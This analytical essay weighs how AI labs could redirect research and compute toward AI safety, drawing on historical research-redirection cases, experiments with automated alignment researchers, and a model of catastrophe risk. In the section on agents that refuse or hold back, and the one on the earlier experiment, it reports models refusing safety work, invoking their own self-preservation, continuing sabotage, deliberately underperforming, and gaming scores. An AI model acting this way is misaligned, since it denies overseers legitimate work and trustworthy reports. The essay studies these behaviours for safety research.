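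Their 2012 working paper of the same title covers 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from 3,423 companies and individuals. To leave out trivial patents, it counts only inventions whose owners had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. Each company faces its own fuel price, which depends on where it expects to sell. If a company had filed two-thirds of its earlier patents in the United States and a third in Japan, American fuel prices count about twice as much for it as Japanese ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

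When the fuel price was 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Past work also made more work of the same kind more likely, which economists call path dependence. By the paper's estimates, a company with twice as many past clean patents as another would file about 24% more new clean ones, and a company with twice as many past dirty patents would file about 47% more new dirty ones. Companies also filed more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where others had filed many.

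Path dependence at first makes a field harder to redirect. In a simulation that kept fuel prices at their 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions did not catch up with the dirty stock until well after 2030. With a permanent 40% price increase in 2006, it caught up in 2020. In 2005 companies filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. By a rough calculation, a 40% higher price would change that to about 83 clean and 82 dirty, which is enough for new clean patents to match new dirty ones almost immediately. Past clean work would then start to attract more clean work.

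Government subsidies for clean car research had no significant effect on clean patents. Most of the money went to improving the efficiency of ordinary engines, and those patents did increase with the subsidies, so funders seem to have got roughly the research they paid for. A safety funder could make the same mistake by paying for work that makes today's chatbots a little more reliable and expecting it to produce ways of controlling much stronger systems.

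There is no sign that the redirected work was worse, since the results held up when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. But with one alternative statistical technique, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents became small and statistically insignificant, although the effect on dirty ones grew. The data also end in 2005 and cover patents rather than sales. Since then, electric and plug-in hybrid cars have grown to more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, helped by cheaper batteries, buyer subsidies and emissions rules as well as fuel prices.

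This case gives some support to the view that capability research has to be limited first, because the fuel price made the unwanted research less profitable while making the alternative more profitable. But the price was moderate and lasting, and no government had to cap engine research.

### COVID-19 and the pivot penalty

The pandemic redirected more scientists in a few months than any grant programme had. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, counted about 210,000 papers on COVID-19 by August 2021. These made up 3.7% of all scientific publications since the start of 2020 and had more than 700,000 authors.

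Funders moved more slowly than scientists. Balaguru and colleagues (2022), in *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020*, found that the NIH spent about 5% of its budget that year on COVID-19 research. Gross and Sampat blame the delay partly on the paperwork grants now require and partly on the NIH's reliance on projects that scientists propose themselves. They think new and faster sources of money, including private "fast grants", were very useful.

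The vaccines were the greatest success. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised a vaccine that December. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent roughly $18 billion, backing several candidates at once and paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The science was already unusually advanced because researchers had spent years on messenger RNA and on the spike proteins of related coronaviruses. Large trials could also show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness. Other urgent problems, such as how to run schools and hospitals safely, got much less coordinated research, and Gross and Sampat argue that a body like the wartime agency could have helped.

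Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the best estimate of what scientists lose by changing fields in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study of about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in their recent work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the paper was a "hit", or among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

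Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' earlier work became hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. They found it in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Work far from a researcher's usual subject was also less likely to be published.

COVID-19 papers generally attracted many citations, but those furthest from their authors' previous work still did worst. The penalty also appeared when events forced researchers to change direction, for example when other scientists retracted papers the researchers had relied on. This makes it less likely that the penalty exists just because weaker researchers change direction more often.

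At these rates, a funder would need more than three papers by researchers who moved furthest from their earlier work to get as many hits as from one by researchers who stayed close to theirs. That could still be worthwhile if the new problem is much more important. Citations are also a poor measure of usefulness in an emergency, when a modest paper on ventilators may save more lives than a famous one on something else. But the penalty strengthens the case for recruiting from neighbouring fields, whose researchers have less to learn.

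Much of the shift to COVID-19 research was temporary, and the number of new papers has fallen since its peak. This was reasonable for most scientists, since the emergency had passed. Safety research would need a longer commitment, because new models keep bringing new problems.

### How AI research narrowed

AI research has already made one large change of direction, which no funder planned. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how the field came to concentrate on deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from large amounts of data. In earlier decades, researchers had also tried to build AI from logical rules and the recorded knowledge of human experts.

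Many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and the 1980s, but they didn't work well at scale until the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. Companies had designed those chips, called graphics processors, for video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, because an idea can win partly by happening to suit the available hardware. Deep learning's success then attracted investment in more data and better chips, which made deep learning more attractive still.

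Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers on a large public archive. They found that the variety of topics had stagnated, and that research involving private companies was less varied than academic research but more influential. Company researchers specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing power and did less work on health applications and on the ethics and social effects of AI.

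Companies have since gained control of most of the necessary resources. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of research following money and compute, though companies seeking profit, rather than society, set the direction.

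Whether the field narrowed too early is debatable. Deep learning has worked far better than its critics expected, so a funder who had spread money evenly across the alternatives would have wasted much of it. The concentration also helps safety researchers, because a method that works on one large language model has a good chance of working on others. But if these systems share a dangerous flaw, nobody will have a mature alternative ready. Klinger and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the industry stayed with a type of reactor that early military demand had favoured, even though it was less suitable for civilian use.

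AI may be having a similar effect on other sciences. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study looked at human scientists using AI, so it doesn't show what agents would do if a manager assigned them to a neglected problem.

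### Comparing the five cases

| | Wartime research | War on cancer | Car engines | COVID-19 | AI and deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid** | US government | US government | Carmakers, responding to what drivers paid for fuel | Governments, charities and drug companies | Mostly technology companies and their investors |
| **Control of resources** | Very high: 78% of top physicists involved by October 1941 | High: the main public funder of the field | None directly; fuel taxes only changed what was profitable | Partial: about 5% of the NIH's 2020 budget | Very high: 96% of the largest models in 2021 |
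| **Did the knowledge exist?** | Mostly | Only for some cancers | Largely | Yes for vaccines, less so for treatments | Yes, but it had to wait for chips and data |
| **Could people test success?** | Yes, in the field | Slowly, over years | Yes, on the road and in sales | Yes for vaccines, within months | Yes, through benchmarks and sales |
| **Did quality suffer?** | No clear sign, but basic research had to wait | Reviewers thought contract work more variable | No clear sign | Yes for researchers far from their field | Influential work, but less variety |
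| **Did it last?** | Yes: over 50% more patenting than Britain and France by 1970 | Yes for the larger budget, with falling death rates only after 1991 | Probably, because past clean work led to more | Only partly | Yes, and it reinforced itself |

The wartime programme, the vaccines, the cleaner engines and the rise of deep learning all had existing knowledge to draw on and quick tests of success. The war on cancer lacked both for most of the diseases it was meant to cure. The clear successes also had customers: the military bought radar, governments bought vaccines, drivers wanted to spend less on fuel, and technology companies wanted better products.

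Control of resources is a weaker guide to whether redirection will work. The cancer institute had a large budget but could not produce a cure. The carmakers' research changed direction even though no government controlled their laboratories. A funder with enough money can probably change what people study in almost any field, but whether the new research succeeds depends much more on the problem.

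Five cases can't establish a general rule. Historians and economists tend to study famous programmes, so small failures are missing. There are also more possible explanations than cases to test them on. For example, existing knowledge and quick tests nearly always occur together in these five, so we can't tell which matters more. Two of the cases were emergencies, when people accept orders and disruption they would otherwise resist. Sampat notes that researchers have done little to evaluate large targeted programmes, including the war on cancer.

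The cases are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. The wartime programme shows that a central authority can sometimes direct research usefully, and the war on cancer shows that a large budget does not always bring a solution.

### Which of these conditions AI safety meets

AI safety has an advantage that few earlier reform efforts had, because a lab's management controls its chips and agents and could redirect a larger share of its research than the cancer institute ever could. Funders outside the labs have far less control, and their position is closer to that of a government that can only change the price of fuel.

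Researchers have the knowledge they need to solve some safety problems but not others. Developing better tests for dangerous capabilities, which ranked high in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, is like developing radar, where people largely knew what to build. Gaining a deep understanding of how models work is more like trying to cure cancer in 1971, when much of the necessary knowledge was missing.

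Safety problems also differ in how easily success can be tested. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether a monitoring tool finds it, thousands of times a day. They can't yet test whether a method will work on a system much more capable than any that exists, or be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will do the same elsewhere. Cancer researchers could count deaths and slowly adjust their approach, but safety researchers who wait for that kind of evidence may get it only after the harm has happened.

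The biggest difference between AI safety research and radar research is probably that no one buys protection against the rarest and largest harms the way the military bought radar. There is also less agreement on the goal of safety research than there was on the goal of radar research in 1941, and nobody can declare the safety work finished.

Path dependence currently favours capability research, which has more data, tools and experienced people, but it could eventually help safety in the same way. If agents build good testing tools and collections of known failures now, later safety work will be easier and more attractive, much as early patents in clean technology led to more of them. The wartime clusters suggest that such effects can continue for decades after the first funder leaves, but those clusters grew in places that were already strong in the field and had customers. The reactor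 example is a reason to start with several approaches, because the first to attract large investment may be hard to abandon later.

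## How readily automated researchers take up safety problems

The scientists in the historical cases had spent years learning their subjects, whereas a lab can reassign its agents overnight. But the best evidence that agents do good safety research comes from problems that already have a scoring method, and many important safety problems don't have one.

### What replaces switching costs

Changing a few words in an agent's instructions can change what it chooses to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had coding agents choose their own research questions and adjusted the instructions over 13 trial runs. While the instructions named computer science as the field, the model gpt-6.1-sol mostly proposed studies of computer systems, and in its last run with those instructions it chose to study caches, which store results for reuse. Fujimura then deleted the field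 and suggested societal problems instead. In the next run, 14 of the model's 15 candidate questions were about society, and it chose to study how to monitor drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

This was not a controlled test, because other parts of the instructions also changed and most versions were run only once. Still, the medical scientists Myers studied wanted about four times the expected funding to make a far smaller change of topic.

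The remaining difficulties arise when developers train the model and when people judge its work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to learn from and few experts to give feedback. He adds that AI systems are generally better at tasks that people have tried hard to make them good at.

Developers have so far put more effort into automating capability research than safety research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the pseudonymous writer frmsaul notes that several benchmarks already test whether models can do AI research and development, and that some data companies sell training tasks specifically for it. Labs also build or buy safety research tasks, but frmsaul knows of only two small companies that specialise in them and of no large, popular benchmark. Agents reassigned to safety research might therefore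 be less skilled at it than at capability research.

### Agents that refuse or hold back

Some models have also resisted safety work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused safety tasks much more often than general ones, such as improving a model's mathematics. Sometimes they objected that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping, or that an AI system should not help train itself without human approval. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The researchers chose safety topics likely to provoke unusual behaviour, so the results probably exaggerate how often models would refuse ordinary safety work.

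Models also refused outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help one of the institute's researchers edit transcripts for a study of whether models know they are being tested until the researcher explained why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

Developers seem able to fix these refusals. UK AISI later tested four newer Claude models, and the two most advanced, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview, almost never refused. But all four sometimes completed only part of a task. The institute also placed models partway through projects where earlier steps had begun to undermine the research, and Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases.

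Covert underperformance is a bigger problem for steering than refusal, because a manager can see a refusal and use another model. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A lab that relied on such a model could report that a large share of its automated research goes to safety, but get much less safety research than that share implies.

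### What agents study when left to choose

In Fujimura's first run, the instructions named no field. The agent listed two ideas, chose a classical probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes of a three-hour limit. In a later run, 7 of 15 ideas concerned storage, compression and similar constraints. The instructions had placed these kinds of limits on the run itself, and the agent apparently took its topics from them.

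When the instructions described the readers as future AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly proposed studies of how AI models behave and how research is done. In one run it chose to test whether AI agents check their work less when results support a hypothesis. That is close to safety research, though nobody had asked it to work on safety. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which agents choose freely between safety and capability problems.

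Agents may largely reproduce the priorities of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with human papers from 2026 in fields such as code generation and automated research. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than they matched the papers' methods and research plans. If this holds for safety, agents left to themselves will work on the problems that researchers already favour and neglect the rest, though their methods may be less predictable.

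Their ideas are also less varied than people's. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five AI models and five ways of organising the agents. They gave each agent five related papers and told it to propose something new. They measured variety with software that places texts with similar meanings close together, taking the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, so the agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out.

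The agents also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human papers did. They covered 28.5% of the next year's most common keywords in their field, while the human papers covered 36.5%. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in variety, so a stronger model may not solve the problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because many people with different training wrote the human papers. But a lab that replaced a hundred researchers with copies of one model would lose those differences in training.

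### Ten measurable failures

In the fullest test of agents on safety problems, the agents did not choose which problems to work on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had benchmarks and assigned automated alignment researchers to reduce them. These are agents that propose and test methods for making models behave as intended.

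First, four agents surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel. Each wrote a short paper proposing a method before seeing any results. A separate Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Each agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator that the agent could not tamper with scored the result. The agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard, and kept working for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

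For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes:

closed = (*score* − *baseline*) ÷ (1 − *baseline*).

A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives an overall score of 30%, while closing half the gap on both gives 50%.

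| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
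| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

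For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvements did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that all ten of the trained models became worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as leaving capabilities intact, but these drops passed the check for this because it tested only 200 prompts and allowed for chance variation, so it could catch only large losses. A lab would want a stricter check before using the methods in a product.

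In another test, closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. But it had optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten failures.

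### Against 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best one. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the chosen method look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

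For deception, how well the agents compare with humans depends heavily on which human proposals they are measured against. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both used the same basic idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. So the experiment is good evidence that agents can cheaply find strong methods through trial and error, but weak evidence that their ideas are better than experts'.

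Checking the work may now cost more than producing it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for the full 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost at most $9,600, not counting the chips that trained the models. The agents produced about 1,600 methods across all runs. Paying a researcher the study's rate of $150 an hour to spend 15 minutes reading each method would cost about $60,000.

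Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that had none. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues call such an idea a "research direction", but it is a choice of method. People had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks, so the result does not suggest that agents can set a safety agenda.

### The earlier experiment

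The agents' success depends partly on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 is the strong model's full potential, two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

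This method transferred less reliably than those of the later study. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks, while the second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might have worked. But agents that tune a method to particular models and data can easily find tricks that don't work on others.

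The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In the later study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

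In the earlier experiment, agents made much more progress when each was given a different starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. Without different starting points, they quickly converged on a few similar ideas. In the later study, giving each of five agents a different idea from a human made no difference. Those agents ran on a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, which may have given them enough variety. Even so, 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. A manager who wants several approaches should probably assign them explicitly.

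### Three kinds of alignment work

Both experiments belong to the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, once people have decided what they are aiming for.
- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
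- **Direct work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Empirical safety research needs much the same skills as capability research, so Cotton-Barratt expects it to become automated anyway and sees little need to speed this up. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. An experiment can show whether a training method proposed by an agent raised a score, but if the agent proposes a new account of what it means for an AI system to be honest, people have to judge whether it is right, and they may disagree.

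Carlsmith makes a similar distinction and notes that human researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good. He is more hopeful about empirical work, because people have a decent record of judging ordinary science. He also thinks automated empirical researchers could help with conceptual work by testing ways of evaluating research that people find hard to judge.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. If agents can run almost any experiment but people still have to decide what to measure, extra compute will mostly answer questions that people have already asked. He concludes that better measures are more valuable when a lot of automated empirical work is coming.

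### Which areas speed up first

One informal forecast supports Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that capability research will be easier to automate for a time. It compares five areas of capability research with five of safety research, and predicts that most of the capability areas will become ten times faster before the safety areas do. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and added the scores, giving more weight to the factors that seemed most important.

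Five of the factors favour capability research. It has clearer feedback, more data to learn from and stronger commercial incentives, and it depends more on engineering than on new insights. An AI system that secretly pursued its own aims would also have more reason to sabotage safety research than capability research. One factor favours safety research, because it needs less compute. The last factor, task length, favours neither.

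The forecaster expects improvements in the software around AI agents and in training efficiency to come first. The main exception among the capability areas is better algorithms for a model's initial training, because testing them takes so much compute that faster researchers would help less. Among the safety areas, the forecaster expects work on tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrustworthy models to speed up first, and work on alignment theory last.

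The forecast is only a rough guide. The forecaster spent about a week on it, was unsure of the scores and the weights, and said all the areas might speed up at nearly the same time. A critic objected that the forecaster had assumed capability research needs little creativity, when past leaps had come from new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The forecaster agreed that the prediction would matter much less if powerful AI came from a different approach.

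The need for human judgement could hold safety back even if agents were equally good at both kinds of research. Suppose people have to do a share *h* of a project, and agents do the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then becomes

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

times faster. If agents work ten times faster, a capability project that needs people for 5% of the work speeds up 6.9 times, and a safety project that needs them for 20% speeds up only 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast agents could not speed up the safety project more than fivefold. Halving the human share to 10% would do slightly better than that, at 5.3 times, with the same agents. These percentages are invented, but the formula shows why making safety work easier to judge could be worth more than buying extra compute.

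### Work that gathers where the scores are

A lab could also respond to the difficulty by giving its agents only the safety problems that are easy to score. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI scientists' choice of problems already suffers from the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of relying on what is easy to measure and ignoring everything else. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that agents can't tell from a score which lines of research to abandon or investigate further, and that without outside direction they tend to make small refinements to the best result so far.

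The study of 41 million papers that FQxI describes gives this worry some support, because scientists who used AI tended to work in established fields. Tang and Yang's results also lend it some support. But neither study shows that measurability was the cause. Besides better measures, established fields have more data and more papers to build on. Tang and Yang assigned their agents to research areas instead of letting them choose.

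The alignment experiments can't settle the question either, because the researchers deliberately picked problems with good metrics. But they do show how the narrowing could happen unintentionally. A manager who sees agents close 82% of the gap on deception for a few thousand dollars will be tempted to give them more problems with good metrics and fewer without.

Wen and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that agents that take over well-specified problems free people to work on vaguer and riskier ideas. On this view, it is fine for agents to concentrate on measurable problems as long as people move to the less measurable ones. That depends on the lab keeping its human safety researchers and giving them time and compute for work that produces no quick results, when it could just as easily have them supervise the agents.

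### Benchmarks as calls for proposals

The most common remedy is to build more safety benchmarks. A benchmark is much like a request for applications from scientists, in that it specifies a problem and offers a reward. Benchmarks may work better than such requests, because agents don't need higher pay to take on an unfamiliar topic. They can also improve agents' skills, since a lab can train its next model on similar tasks.

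frmsaul proposes a large benchmark that covers many kinds of safety research. It would tell researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and could help expose a model that underperforms on purpose. Labs might also compete for the top score. Some narrower benchmarks already exist, including AuditBench, which tests how well agents can audit a model's alignment.

To choose benchmarks, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate. They rejected any benchmark on which the model they wanted to improve already scored above 0.9 or below 0.05, because a high score leaves little room for improvement and a low one may mean that the model lacks the ability altogether. Researchers have to repeat the selection as models improve.

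Benchmarks can't cover failures that are undiscovered or too rare to appear in tests. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may emerge only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training they used. Safety research could then fall behind capability research even if every problem had a good benchmark.

A poor benchmark can also do harm. Cotton-Barratt warns that people may be better at designing sensible training than at measuring its results. If so, optimising for the best available score could produce a less aligned system than following their own judgement would. The spread of scores in the table creates a similar risk, because a lab could advertise its 96% on reward hacking even though that score is for a two-billion-parameter model on a few specific tests.

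Another concern is that automating safety research could also advance capabilities. frmsaul expects this effect to be small because so much talent and money already go into capabilities. That seems reasonable for tasks such as auditing a model for hidden flaws, but less so for general skill at running experiments, which Cotton-Barratt thinks safety and capabilities research largely share.

Because benchmarks direct agents so effectively, benchmark designers should first consider how much a problem matters. In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, specialists considered eight areas important but unlikely to progress quickly. Even a rough way to score progress in one of those areas would probably change more than another test for sycophancy.

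### Testing agents on both kinds of research

Almost every piece of this evidence covers only safety or only capability research, so it can't show whether agents are worse at safety. A direct comparison might use 20 safety problems and 20 capability problems on which human teams had taken about equally long to make progress. The same agents would work on every problem with equal compute. Human teams would work separately on the same problems, and they too could test and revise their ideas. Researchers would build a numerical score for a random half of the problems in each field and provide only a written description for the rest. Experts would judge every result without knowing who produced it, then judge it again after it had been tried on a more capable generation of models.

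If the agents' advantage over people were as large in safety research as in capability research, on problems with and without scores, steering would mostly require allocating compute to safety. If safety lagged only on problems without scores, building benchmarks would help more. If it lagged on scored problems too, that would suggest that the models lack training in safety research or are holding back. If the safety results looked good at first but failed on the next generation of models, the scores would be misleading.

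A second group of agents could choose freely from the same 40 problems after reading expert ratings of each one's importance. Because the problems with scores were chosen at random, any extra interest in them would be due to the scores. If agents passed over more important problems to work on scored ones, a lab that wanted progress on the hardest safety questions would have to assign those questions and keep people working on them.

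## What moving compute to safety research buys, and who pays

However good agents become at safety research, the chips they run on have to come from customers or from capability research. Gan built the model behind the 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety and customers to compare how much taking chips from each source lowers the risk of catastrophe per unit of service customers lose.

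### One lab over eighteen months

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. A lab that keeps the 50/5/45 split gets through this period in 18 months, while its total compute doubles every six. Capability is an index that runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and it rises at the pace

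*φ* × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*.

Here *K* is the lab's total compute and *x* is again capability research's share of it. The factor *φ* measures how productive research is with the lab's current best model. It rises tenfold over the period because stronger models do research faster. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

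Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that lowers the danger of every later model. At the usual 5% share, each month of work cuts all later risk by about 8%, which halves it roughly every eight months. Extra chips help less than one might expect, because the monthly gain is multiplied by

½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%),

where *s* is safety's share. In other words, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from studying models it has already released. Doubling safety's share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

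The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The monthly risk of it is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

The term *h* is "state risk", the risk of operating a model of a given capability. It accumulates for as long as the lab operates the model, because the model keeps getting chances to act against its developers. The term *k* is "step risk", the risk of training a more capable model. Its total depends on how far capability rises, not on how quickly. A slower lab therefore takes on more state risk, but it has more time to build up safety knowledge before the most dangerous models arrive.

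Gan then looks for the division of compute that minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. In the main comparisons, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

### Moving ten points

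Suppose the lab triples safety research's share of compute from 5% to 15%, which speeds up learning by 37%. If the ten percentage points come from capability research, that share falls from 50% to 40%, and the pace of capability progress at any given date and capability level falls to √(40 ÷ 50), or 89%, of what it would have been. If they come from the compute used to serve customers, the pace doesn't change. The table shows the results for each case, using Gan's equations and baseline numbers.

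| | No change | Ten points from customers | Ten points from capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability / safety / customers** | 50 / 5 / 45 | 50 / 15 / 35 | 40 / 15 / 45 |
| **Pace at a given date and capability** | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Safety learning per month** | 100% | 137% | 137% |
| **End of the takeoff period** | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 19.3 |
| **Modelled probability of catastrophe** | 75% | 57% | 53% |

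Most of the improvement comes from the additional safety research. The delay of about five weeks takes off another four percentage points.

The square root also makes slowing down less effective. With constant total compute, cutting capability research from 50% to 15% would stretch two years of work to about three years and eight months, rather than the nearly seven years in the earlier example, where the pace fell in proportion to the chips. A lab that slowed down this way but kept safety at 5% would do slightly less safety research than one that doubled safety's share to 10% and didn't slow down. Growing compute shortens the delay further, because a slowed lab does its later work with more chips. Gan calculates that halving the capability share would delay the end of the takeoff period by 7.5 months if compute stayed constant, but by only 4.1 months if compute kept doubling every six months.

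### Who should pay

Judging by the table, taking the chips from capability research seems better, but customers lose out either way. If the chips come from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period. If the chips come from capability research, customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more chips, because slower research prolongs the takeoff period, and the lab needs chips for capability research until that period ends. If all the freed chips can then serve customers at once, customers' share jumps from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay is a large loss to them. If the chips are unsuited to serving customers, the share stays at 45% and the loss is much smaller.

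Gan compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research, at a lab that already gives about 15% of its compute to safety. Moving one more percentage point from customers reduces the services they would have received during the takeoff period by 1.3%. Moving it from capability research instead removes 25% more risk. Customers then lose 2.1% of those services if the freed chips can serve them at once, which makes capability research the worse source. If the chips can't, customers lose 1.2%, and capability research is the better source. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period. Above that share, compute for extra safety research should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

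That threshold depends heavily on how much compute capability research already has. Losing ten percentage points takes away a fifth of a 50% share but only about a seventh of a 73% share, so the lab with more research compute slows down less. Gan finds that once capability research has more than 64% of the compute, the compute for safety should come from there, no matter how many chips customers could use.

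Anthropic seems to be in that position. According to its share-offering filing, which Gan cites, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to other uses in that half-year. Gan concludes that Anthropic should free compute for extra safety research by slowing capability work, not by further rationing customers who already want more than it can supply. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the share for capability work could be below 64%. The way labs divide their compute spending also changes quickly. Outside estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

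Whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research also depends on how much customers value extra chips. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of its quantity. If the value levels off faster, customers who have few chips lose more by giving some up, relative to what they gain from a large share later, and the chips should come from capability research. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI services that suggest the value levels off much faster, though customers may find more uses for the chips over a longer period.

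At the 11.5% limit, however, the source of the chips hardly matters in the baseline. The best plan Gan found that takes chips only from customers leaves the risk less than one percentage point higher than the best plan that can also cut capability research. The gap grows to 8.5 points if capability research starts with 65% of the compute and the freed chips can't serve customers. A larger programme should also take a greater share of its chips from capability research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

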